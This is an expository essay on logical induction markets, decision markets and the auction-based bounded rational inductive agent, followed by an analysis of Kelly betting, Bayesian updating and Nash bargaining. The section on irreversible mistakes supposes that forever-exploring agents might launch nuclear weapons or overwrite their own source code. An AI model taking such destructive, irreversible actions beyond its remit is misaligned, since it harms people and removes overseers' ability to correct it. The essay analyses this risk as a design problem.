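In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach 1, the prices of disprovable statements approach 0, and if A implies B, the price of B ends up at least as high as the price of A. This alone is not hard to achieve, since a program could give every statement a price of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appeared. The more useful results concern prices before any proof appears.

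If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each single case can still be proved by running the program. After enough cases, the market prices the statement that the next output will be 0, 1 or 2 near 1, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" also come to add up to 1, even while the market has no good way to tell which is true.

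When no efficient method can find a pattern in the answers, the prices approach the frequencies of those answers. If certain very distant digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

The prices are also calibrated in the long run. Among statements priced near 0.80, the fraction that are true approaches 80%, if that fraction converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole group is true. A price of 0.50 is reasonable for every statement, but after a very large group turns out true, the prices look badly calibrated because far more than half of the statements so far are true.

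Some of the statements concern the market's own prices. Today's price for a statement approaches today's estimate of its later price, so any rise expected tomorrow is already reflected in today's price. Roughly, given that the later price will be above 0.95, today's probability for the statement is at least about 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust. The price of the paradoxical statement "the price of this statement today is below 0.8" approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it is on.

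### Every logical inductor fits some market

Conversely, any prices that meet the criterion are prices at which some market of traders balances, even if an algorithm with no traders in it produced them.

Suppose one trader can't exploit a given sequence of prices, and a second trader always places the opposite order. Their orders cancel at those prices, but this alone proves nothing, because they would also cancel at absurd prices. The second trader must also be able to keep trading on a finite budget. If the first trader could gain without limit, the second could lose without limit and would go broke. Since the first trader's gains have a ceiling, the second can trade forever with a budget above that ceiling. The argument extends to all efficient traders at once if each one's weight is small enough to keep their combined gains finite.

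The result means that no efficient trader can exploit a system's prices if and only if those prices balance a market containing every efficient trader. It doesn't show that a system with such prices contains anything that trades. The balancing trader is built specifically to offset the others' trades at any price, so the same market would also balance at many other prices.

### Where classical logic comes in

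The construction assumes classical logic, because every world makes exactly one of A and "not A" true. A market maker could get the same effect by paying 1 for any pair of one share of A and one share of "not A". If the shares cost 0.50 and 0.45, traders would buy pairs for 0.95 and redeem them at a profit until the prices added up to 1. The designer supplies the rule in both versions, so prices that end up as ordinary probabilities are not independent evidence for classical logic or probability theory.

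An unpublished variant uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so the prices of A and "not A" need not add up to 1. Adding the assumption that either A or "not A" holds restores ordinary probabilities.

A more radical approach starts with a market and derives a logic from it. The goods can be anything with a price between 0 and 1, not just statements. One good implies another if swapping the first for the second can never lose money. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains is worth at least as much as a ticket that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning. Swapping the second ticket for the first is therefore always safe, just as "rain and clouds" implies "rain". Money is also a good, and it corresponds to "true" because its price is always 1 and nothing is ever worth more.

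Negation corresponds to short selling, or selling a good one doesn't own and owing it to the buyer. A short seller must set aside 1 unit in case the price rises to its maximum, so the position is worth 1 minus the price. Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1, defines "not" by the same formula. Proofs need no special treatment, because a rich enough trader could hold a statement's price at 1 by outbidding everyone else. This is still a sketch without a full computable construction, and the resulting logic depends on which exchanges the market maker offers.

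### What the guarantees leave out

Nearly all the guarantees describe what happens eventually. They allow any price to be badly wrong on any given day, and no algorithm can calculate in general how long the errors will last. Suppose one could. For every statement and every threshold below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, it would give a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the statement had a proof. One could then find out whether any statement had a proof by searching for one while checking the price against these thresholds. If a proof exists, the search finds it. If not, the price settles below 1 and eventually fails to stay above some threshold after the given day. But no algorithm can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof, so no algorithm can calculate these days.

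The construction is also far too slow to use. It simulates an ever-growing list of programs and searches combinations of prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting observations, which considers every computable hypothesis and which no computer can run exactly. A market with only simpler traders would run faster but would miss patterns that those traders couldn't find. Users can't direct the market's computation toward one question, such as a conjecture that matters for a decision.

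The method also applies outside mathematics. If the statements described the pixels of a camera image and the deductive process reported each new frame, the same market would learn to predict the images. In either case, the market combines beliefs, not goals. A trader profits by buying a statement for less than it is worth, whether the statement describes something good or bad.

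## Can a market choose actions as well as predict?

A logical inductor produces probabilities, but an agent also has to act. One approach is to open a market for each available action, let traders bet on the reward it would bring, and take the action with the highest price. But the market can settle bets on an action only if the agent takes it, so if an action's price is too low, the agent may never take it and discover the error.

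### How a wrong price can last forever

Suppose an agent chooses every day between two actions, Five and Ten, which bring rewards of 5 and 10. A share in an action pays that action's reward if the agent takes it. Otherwise, the market cancels all trades in that share and returns the money. There are two traders, and each share's price is the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth.

| Action | Grim's estimate (wealth 90) | Sunny's estimate (wealth 10) | Price |
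|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The agent takes Five. The price of Five was correct, so nobody gains or loses, and the market cancels the trades in Ten. The next day both traders have the same wealth as before, and the agent takes Five again. A single trial of Ten would cost Grim 9 for every share it had sold, but Grim's bets prevent the trial. An honest pessimist with enough money would have the same effect as a malicious trader.

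Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that a logical inductor can have this fault too. The logical induction criterion rules out prices that an efficient trader could exploit, but if the market always returns Sunny's money, Sunny can't exploit the price of Ten.

### Trying actions at random

Economists met the same problem in decision markets, a term that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits to Robin Hanson. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes them as a set of prediction markets, one for each action, and a decision rule that uses the final prices to choose an action. If the rule always picks the action with the best forecast, it can reward traders for lying.

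For example, suppose action A is worth 6 and has a price of 6, while action B is worth 5 and has a price of 1. A forecaster earns money by making the price of the chosen action more accurate. If it corrects B's price to 5, the agent still takes A and the forecaster earns nothing. If it also pushes A's price down to 4, the agent takes B. The forecaster then earns money for correcting B and loses none for mispricing A, because the agent didn't choose A.

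The standard remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen. A decision scoring rule, which bases payment on the forecast, the action and the outcome, can then reward honest forecasts. One way is to divide each payment by the probability of the action. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, a forecast about it counts 100 times as much when it is taken, so on average it matters as much as any other forecast. But the forecaster's possible losses are also 100 times as large, and the agent sometimes has to take actions that look bad.

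*Density Zero Exploration* considers how rare these random trials can be. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected total number of trials is 1, and a rich enough Grim could survive them. If the agent always explores 1% of the time, Grim eventually goes broke, but the agent keeps making random choices at that rate forever. A probability of 1/n avoids both problems, because the expected number of trials grows without limit while their frequency falls to zero.

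Grim could get around this schedule by betting only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chances of a trial on those days are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to an average of only two trials in total. The proposed solution is to keep a separate schedule for every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* notes that the guarantee can still fail if traders have to wait a long time to learn whether a random trial took place.

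Random trials can also mislead an agent when the environment predicts what it will do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an example based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75, while one that always takes B earns 0.25. But because B pays more than A whenever p is above zero, an agent that compares the options through random trials moves toward B and lowers its reward.

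### Promises that the agent has to test

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, an agent faces a sequence of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent does not have to randomise. It observes only the reward for the option it takes, and the theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

The subagents are called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option and states its own estimate of the reward. It is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

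- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests refute it. To check this, one adds up the reward minus the promise over all the tests, and this total, the hypothesis's record, must fall without limit.

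Consider Five and Ten again, ignoring the scale of the rewards. One hypothesis always recommends Ten and promises 10. The promise holds in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, so from some day on, the agent's estimate must be at least 10. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn 10 on average, which means taking Ten almost every time. Grim can't prevent this, because a hypothesis can promise a reward for an option but cannot bet against one.

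On a day when every option is poor, a hypothesis can promise little, so a low reward doesn't count against it. A simpler theory might drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis had earned the highest average reward, but then the better hypothesis would look worse if the agent happened to test it on poor days.

### An auction that builds such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one with an auction:

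1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis, whether it won or not, receives a small allowance.

Suppose a hypothesis called Bluff starts with 90 units, recommends Five and promises 10. Another, Steady, starts with 10 units, recommends Ten and promises 9. Leaving out the allowances, the auctions go as follows:

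| Round | Bluff's wealth | Bluff's bid | Steady's wealth | Steady's bid | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Five |
| 2 | 85 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Five |
| 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Five |
| 18 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | Ten |
| 19 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 9 | Ten |

Grim could keep the agent from Ten at no cost, but Bluff loses 5 units every time it wins and can afford only 17 wins.

With allowances, Bluff will eventually save enough to win again. This is deliberate, because a hypothesis that has lost money may just have been unlucky. A logical inductor can test an untrusted trader with little risk by letting it place tiny bets that barely move the price, but to test a hypothesis about actions, the agent has to do what the hypothesis recommends.

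Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, but the average amount handed out per round must approach zero. One schedule that meets both requirements gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n.

These requirements explain why the auction produces a BRIA. The winners can overpay only with money from the allowances, because no hypothesis can spend more than it has. Under this schedule, the allowances add up to about 12.3 units over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent's average estimate exceeds its average reward by at most about 0.012. The auction also satisfies coverage, because a rejected hypothesis must have less wealth than the reward it promised, which is at most 1. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis while its total allowance grows without limit, the hypothesis must have lost almost all of that money in tests.

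### Comparison with an auction for control

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* writes out the auction for control as a short program, which makes the two easy to compare:

| | Auction for control | BRIA auction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a bid | The bidder's wealth | The bidder's wealth |
| Who acts | The highest bidder | The highest bidder |
| Who receives the bid | The previous actor | Nobody, so the money leaves the market |
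| What the winner collects | The reward and the next winner's bid | The reward |
| What an accurate bid estimates | All future reward | The reward for this decision |
| Money from other sources | Starting capital for newcomers | Allowances for every hypothesis, forever |

On a one-step problem, the Hayek machine makes the same payments as the BRIA auction, because in both the winner collects the reward and pays a bid that no other bidder receives. On longer problems, a Hayek program can profit by reaching a good position and selling it to another program. A BRIA hypothesis has no position to sell, so it gains nothing by preparing for later decisions.

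The theory is designed for this short-sighted case. In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the reward for the next 1,000 days. A BRIA should still take the blue box.

### What the agent is sure to earn

The BRIA auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, because it only has to find the highest bid. The logical inductor has to search for a set of prices at which its trading firm can't profit.

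However, a BRIA needs at least slightly more compute than its hypotheses are allowed to use. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, and it would not be a BRIA.

Two further theorems set a minimum for the agent's average reward. Under the first, if an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, a BRIA earns at least that much on average. This is because when a hypothesis recommends the option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount, the reward never falls below what was promised.

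This also works when the environment responds to the agent's choice. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would face a contradiction, because whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would be better. A BRIA finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes B, and learns to take A almost every time. In the Newcomb example, a BRIA that doesn't randomise gets 0.75 whenever it takes A and 0.25 whenever it takes B, so it learns to take A.

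The second theorem concerns rewards that are fixed but too hard to predict. Suppose one option's reward is a very distant binary digit of π, and the agent can't predict such digits better than chance. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.49 will, on average, do slightly better than it promises. The same is true of any promise below 0.5, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average. If a second option always gives 0.6, the agent learns to take it, but if that option gives only 0.4, the agent learns to choose the digit.

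### When these agents play one another

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2, so a BRIA will earn at least that much on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, including cooperating nearly all the time. For example, each agent might estimate its reward at 0.5 and occasionally test hypotheses that promise more, while the other agent defects in those rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns only 0.2, so its record falls by 0.8 with every test. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for cooperating earns nothing in its tests, so the agent may reject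 it too.

The proof relies on agents built to coordinate their tests, so it gives little indication of what two ordinary auctions would learn. Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies would learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that won by recommending defection would win in both auctions and earn only 0.2. If the agents differ, a hypothesis in one may get it to defect while the other cooperates. In his experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, but their hypotheses were simple and did not coordinate with those in the other agent. Oesterheld said he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise unless the two auctions were carefully matched.

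### Slow learning and irreversible mistakes

The guarantees describe the long run, not how soon a good hypothesis will take over. Suppose a rich hypothesis bids 0.5 in every round, and a better one is tenth on the list. With allowances of 1/(n × i²), the better hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also meet the requirements and would reduce the wait to about 660 rounds. But they would give more money to bad hypotheses, which would raise the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds from about 0.012 to 0.10.

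A BRIA also never stops making mistakes, although they become rarer. If it has to price a bet on a fair coin every day, it will come to choose one half on nearly all days. But Oesterheld said it would still choose every other price infinitely often, because some hypothesis recommends each one.

This is dangerous if one of the options does permanent damage. If a hypothesis recommends that option and keeps promising more than the others, its allowances will eventually let it win. Afterwards, the agent could still satisfy both conditions, even if every remaining option gave no reward. A designer could remove the dangerous option, but would have to know about it in advance.

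*Musings on Exploration* makes the same objection to logical inductors that explore forever, since they might try actions such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting their own source code. It argues that an agent should experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, and should at first let a human decide when it suspects a trap. But an agent that scores each decision separately, as a BRIA does, cannot weigh a lasting loss against what it might learn.

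### Why longer plans are difficult

Oesterheld suggested extending the auction by paying each winner a share of all later rewards, with more distant rewards counting for less. A hypothesis could then profit from a good plan, but it would have to win many auctions in a row to carry the plan out. It would also have to bid less, because another hypothesis might interrupt the plan with a foolish action.

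*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a bidder buy a whole sequence of actions at once. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day, with a reward of 15 for heads and 5 for tails. The reward averages 10, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to it. But if owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, another bidder, the Hyena, can wait for the toss and buy the right for, say, 11 only if the coin lands heads. The first bidder then receives 11 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 8, so it will no longer bid above 8. The agent might then choose an action worth 9 instead of this one, which is worth 10.

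If owners can refuse to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy control for long periods and use the income to keep competitors out. Another solution is to let the first bidder set different prices for heads and tails, but it would then have to track many details that don't affect the average. A separate prediction market could supply the odds, but if it were tied too closely to the auction, wrong prices could again keep actions from being tried, and so never be corrected.

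## Are Kelly betting, Bayesian updating and Nash bargaining the same rule?

When Clouds and Calendar bet on rain, wealth moved toward the better forecaster. Because both followed Kelly betting, it moved by exactly the amounts given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Kelly betting also maximises the same kind of product as Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties who want different things. If all three were one rule, a single market could both learn which subagents to trust and divide control fairly among them. The equalities hold, but each has its own conditions.

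### Betting in proportion to belief

John Kelly published his rule in 1956, using a horse race as the example. The bettor spreads their whole wealth over the horses. When a horse wins, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by a/m, where a is the fraction staked on that horse and m is the probability implied by its odds (*A resource theory of gambling*, 2025). A bettor who staked 0.8 of their wealth on a winner with an implied probability of 0.6 ends up a third richer.

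A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If the bettor stakes a fraction a of their wealth on a horse priced at m and it wins, their wealth is multiplied by a/m. Since ln(a/m) equals ln a − ln m, and the bettor controls only a, the odds don't affect the best stakes. The bettor should stake on each horse a fraction of wealth equal to their own probability that it will win. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) says the trader should "bet its beliefs".

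This gives the same result as the formula (p − m)/(1 − m) that set Clouds' stake. Clouds had 40 units and a belief of 0.9, and the price of rain was 0.60. If it bet its beliefs, it would spend 36 units on rain, buying 60 shares, and 4 units on a dry day, buying 10 shares at 0.40. Ten shares of each kind together cost 10 units and pay 10 whatever the weather, so holding them is equivalent to holding 10 units in cash. The other 50 rain shares cost 30 units, which is exactly the trade Clouds made.

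### How wealth comes to follow Bayes' rule

Suppose two subagents, High and Low, each have 0.5 units of money in a market and bet on a coin. High's probability for heads is 0.8 and Low's is 0.4. High stakes 0.4 on heads and 0.1 on tails, while Low stakes 0.2 on heads and 0.3 on tails.

Bettors put 0.6 of the money on heads. If the coin lands heads, those who backed heads receive the whole unit, so a claim on 1 unit if heads comes up costs 0.6. By the same reasoning, the price with any number of Kelly bettors is their wealth-weighted average belief, as in the bet on rain.

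After heads, High receives two thirds of the money, because it staked 0.4 of the 0.6. Low receives one third. In general,

new wealth = old wealth × (subagent's probability for what happened) / (market's probability for it)

Bayes' rule has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, times the probability it gave to the observation, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Consider a single reasoner who thinks that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.4 and starts with even odds between the two. This reasoner would go through the same numbers as the market:

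| Tosses so far | High's wealth | Low's wealth | Next price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Heads | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tails | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Heads, heads | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues checked the match in their simulation of 100 Kelly bettors. After an event occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was near two thirds. The spread of wealth almost perfectly fitted the distribution a Bayesian would reach after starting with every frequency equally likely. They also found that when only some traders follow Kelly's rule, wealth still moves among those traders according to Bayes' rule.

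Reading a subagent's wealth as the probability that it is right assumes that one of the subagents is right. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, both High and Low are wrong, and their wealth measures only which has done better so far.

### Judging forecasters before the result is known

Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, extends the method to forecasts that change while bets are still open. In his example, two modellers forecast whether the home team will win a basketball game:

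| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

Each starts with $50, so the first price is 65%, and Bob spends $21.43 on about 33 shares. When he lowers his forecast to 50%, the price falls to 50% and those shares are worth $16.48. With his remaining cash he has about $45, so his share of the wealth has dropped from 50% to 45% before anyone knows who will win. By the last quarter, Alice has again been first to reach the forecast they both settle on, and Bob has lost $9.45 in total. The final score doesn't change this, because two Kelly bettors who agree have no open bets. Bob and Alice do equally well on the usual measures, which average the error of each forecast and ignore the order.

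Beuoy then simulated a game like volleyball, with 110 pairings of a correct model and an incorrect one. After one game, wealth was a better guide to the correct model than the usual measures in 50 pairings and a worse one in 46. After 50 games, with wealth carried over between games, it was worse in only two.

The match with Bayes' rule is less exact here than in the coin example. A full Bayesian update uses the probability each model gave to the events of the first quarter, but a forecast of the final result doesn't include those probabilities. The match would be exact again if Bob and Alice could also bet on those events.

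### How far the market can fall behind its best member

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. High's forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 1.61 if it lands tails. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, over any number of rounds,

market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/w)

for every trader, where w is the trader's starting share of the wealth.

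Each round multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability it gave the outcome, divided by the market's probability. After many rounds, a trader that started with wealth w has w times e raised to the power of the market's total loss minus its own. This is at most 1, because no trader can own more than all the money, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

For example, High's probability for two heads in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the market's is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40. After two heads, High's loss is 0.45 and the market's is 0.92. The gap of 0.47 can grow but never exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

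With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 4.6 in total over any number of rounds, which is less than 0.005 per round over 1,000 rounds. If a trader starts with a millionth of the money, the limit is still only 13.8. A designer can therefore include many unlikely subagents with little loss, as long as they take little compute to run. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. It only compares the market with its traders, so it doesn't guarantee a good market when every trader is bad.

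### Betting less than the full Kelly stake

Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because the full amount makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making the full bet with a more modest belief. A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount acts as if its probability were

λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × market price

If High bets half its full Kelly stake at a price of 0.60, it bets as much as a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.70 would. Its influence on the price also halves, so if Low still bets in full, the price would settle at 0.53 instead of 0.60.

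Wealth in such a market no longer follows Bayes' rule applied to the bettors' original beliefs. In a simulation where 100 bettors each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread than it would have under Bayes' rule, and the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. The price fitted a weighted frequency in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it. Giving less weight to old results is a fault if the true frequency is constant, but could be useful if it drifts.

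In the blog post *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, part of his series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) treats someone who bets half the Kelly amount as two agents with half the money each. One makes full Kelly bets on its own view, and the other trusts the market and never bets. If the first keeps winning, Bayes' rule would leave it with more than half of the money, and the combined stake would rise. Someone who keeps betting half the Kelly amount is in effect moving money back to the cautious agent after every win. This could be sensible for a person who doubts their ability to learn from results.

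Beygelzimer and colleagues propose leaving out that transfer, so the fraction rises after successes and falls after failures. If a bettor starts with equal weight on its own forecasts and the market's, the regret bound guarantees it will lose at most half its wealth.

### Bargaining among possible selves

*Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* describes a person with $100 who can bet at even odds on a coin they think has a 60% chance of landing heads. The person has two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. If the person bets everything on heads, the first self has $200 and the second has nothing. The average, weighted by probability, is $120, the highest any bet can give.

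Suppose instead that each self controls a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self bets $60 on heads and the tails self bets $40 on tails. $40 on each side cancels out, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. The heads self ends up with $120 and the tails self with $80, a probability-weighted average of $104.

Nash bargaining gives the same answer. In its basic form, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. When some parties have more bargaining power than others, each gain is first raised to a power that equals the party's weight. If the weights are the two probabilities, the fallback is no money, and each self values money in proportion to its amount, the bargain maximises

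(wealth after heads)^0.6 × (wealth after tails)^0.4

The logarithm of this product is 0.6 times the logarithm of wealth after heads plus 0.4 times the logarithm of wealth after tails. This is the expected logarithm of wealth, which Kelly betting maximises. The two methods therefore choose the same bet, whether or not the odds are fair.

The choice of fallback does a lot of work in this argument. Suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents for each dollar staked. If the selves bet separately, they waste money by betting against each other, so they can gain by agreeing on one smaller bet. How they share that gain depends on what counts as having no agreement:

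| Arrangement | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bets of $60 and $40 | $117.00 | $78.00 |
| Bargain with a fallback of no money (the Kelly bet) | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| Bargain with the separate bets as the fallback | $119.34 | $79.64 |

Nash bargaining reproduces Kelly betting only when the fallback is that the selves get no money, and the tails self then receives the whole gain. If each self controlled a share of the money and they were really negotiating, betting separately would seem a more natural fallback.

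The bargain also depends on how each self values money. If each self's utility were the logarithm of wealth, the bargain would maximise roughly the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth, and the person would bet less than the Kelly amount.

### The case for giving minorities a share

Garrabrant uses the name "geometric rationality" for methods that tend to maximise a probability-weighted product. He lists Kelly betting, Nash bargaining, Thompson sampling and, "arguably", Bayesian updating. In Thompson sampling, an agent takes each action with the probability that it is the best one.

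These methods look alike because they all maximize the same kind of product. If claimants divide a fixed total, and each share is raised to the power of its claimant's weight, the product of the results is largest when the shares are proportional to the weights. Kelly betting at fair odds divides money this way, and Thompson sampling divides chances of acting. In Bayesian updating, the claimants are the possibilities that the evidence has not excluded, and their weights are their probabilities before the evidence. The product has to leave out the excluded possibilities, because their shares are zero and would make it zero.

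The shared mathematics doesn't show that an agent ought to divide influence in this way. One argument for doing so is that two bettors can then be treated as one agent without changing their net bets. Suppose a second bettor, also with $100, gives heads only a 10% chance and bets $80 on tails. Together, the two have a net bet of $60 on tails. A single bettor with $200 who gives each of their opinions equal weight puts the chance of heads at 35% and also bets $60 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the pair have $120 and $20, and the single bettor has $140. After updating the weights by Bayes' rule, the single bettor makes the same next bet as the pair, $8 on heads.

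If everyone instead bet everything on the likelier side, the pair's bets would cancel out and the single bettor would put $200 on tails. The result would depend on whether the two opinions belonged to one agent or to two. Subagents would then have a reason to fight over group membership, since a narrow majority within a group would control all its money. Garrabrant thinks much of what people call politics consists of such fights.

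His other argument is that winner-take-all betting leaves the losing selves with nothing, and the winning self can't compensate them. But winners do compensate losers if, for example, a company runs 1,000 robots that bet on separate coins and pools the results. Betting everything on heads then earns close to $120 per robot, and Kelly betting with the pooled fund would lead to the same bets. The case for proportional influence is stronger when one event decides everything.

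An agent can divide money in proportion to its beliefs, but it can't turn 60% left and 40% right. When a choice can't be divided, the principle can require choosing at random, so Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* rejects the standard axioms of expected utility.

In general, the outcome of Nash bargaining also depends on how the parties are grouped. Suppose three parties can make 90 units together, and any two of them could make 40 without the third. If all three bargain as individuals who get nothing without a deal, each gets 30. If two of them, A and B, first form a group, they can fall back on 20 each, so the three bargain over only the remaining 50. The third party then gets a third of that, about 17, and A and B get about 37 each. Kelly bettors avoid this problem because forming a group doesn't change what they would have if they didn't bet.

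### The Eisenberg-Gale theorem

Bargaining among possible selves takes place inside one bettor, but bargaining also has an exact link to a market with several traders, called the Fisher market. In this market, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods in fixed supply and have no other use for their money. At equilibrium, each buyer has the best bundle it can afford, and all the goods sell.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in 1959 that the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise the product of the buyers' utilities, each raised to the power of that buyer's budget. This is Nash bargaining in which budgets set bargaining power and buyers get nothing if they fail to agree. Their theorem covered linear utilities, where each unit of a good is always worth the same to a buyer. According to *Matching Markets* (2021), the prices and utilities are also unique in that case.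 Eisenberg later extended the result to any utility that doubles when all quantities double, as *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) notes.

When the product is at its maximum, giving an extra unit of a good to any buyer who already receives some of it would raise the logarithm of the product by the same amount. If this amount is the good's price, each buyer's bundle costs exactly its budget, because utility grows in proportion to quantities. Every good in the bundle also gives the buyer the same extra utility per unit of money, so the buyer can't gain by buying something else. These are the conditions for a market equilibrium.

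A betting market fits this pattern if the goods are shares in heads and shares in tails. High's expected logarithm of wealth is the logarithm of h^0.8 × t^0.2, where h and t are the amounts it will have after heads and after tails. That product is a Cobb-Douglas utility, which *Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* (2019) defines as a product of quantities raised to fixed powers that add up to 1. The product doubles when h and t both double, so Eisenberg's extension applies.

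High and Low each have a budget of one half. In the budget-weighted product, High's heads shares are raised to the power 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Low's to the power 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the product is largest when High gets two thirds of the heads shares. For tails the powers are 0.1 and 0.3, so High gets a quarter of those shares. This allocation, which is also the one in the table of coin tosses, is the market's equilibrium, matches the Bayesian update for either outcome, and is a Nash bargain in which wealth is bargaining power.

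The theorem holds only if each buyer gets nothing without an agreement. If two buyers with equal budgets want the same good, each buys half. If one could get 0.2 of it without an agreement and the other nothing, Nash bargaining would give the first buyer 0.6, which it could not afford. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) replaces fixed budgets with flexible ones to match such bargains.

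*An Equivalence between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2019) proves, more broadly, that methods for dividing goods among people are mathematically equivalent to betting methods that never pay out more than they take in. A bet divides shares in the possible outcomes among the bettors, and each bettor values a share in proportion to how likely it thinks that outcome is.

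### A bargain that doesn't follow Bayes' rule

Unlike Kelly bettors, Eisenberg and Gale's original bettors maximised expected winnings, so each put all its money on the horses with the best expected return, as *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) explains. Unique equilibrium prices still exist, but they generally differ from the average belief.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) gives a formula for the price when there are two outcomes and n equally rich bettors. The price is the median of the bettors' beliefs and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For High and Low, it is the median of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.5 instead of 0.6. High bets everything on heads and Low bets everything on tails. If the coin lands heads, High has all the money after one toss, whereas Bayes' rule would leave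 Low with a third of it.

This market still maximises the budget-weighted product of utilities, so market bargaining produces Bayesian learning only if the bettors also have logarithmic utility. The price also contains less information, since High's belief could rise from 0.8 to 0.99 and the price would stay at 0.5.

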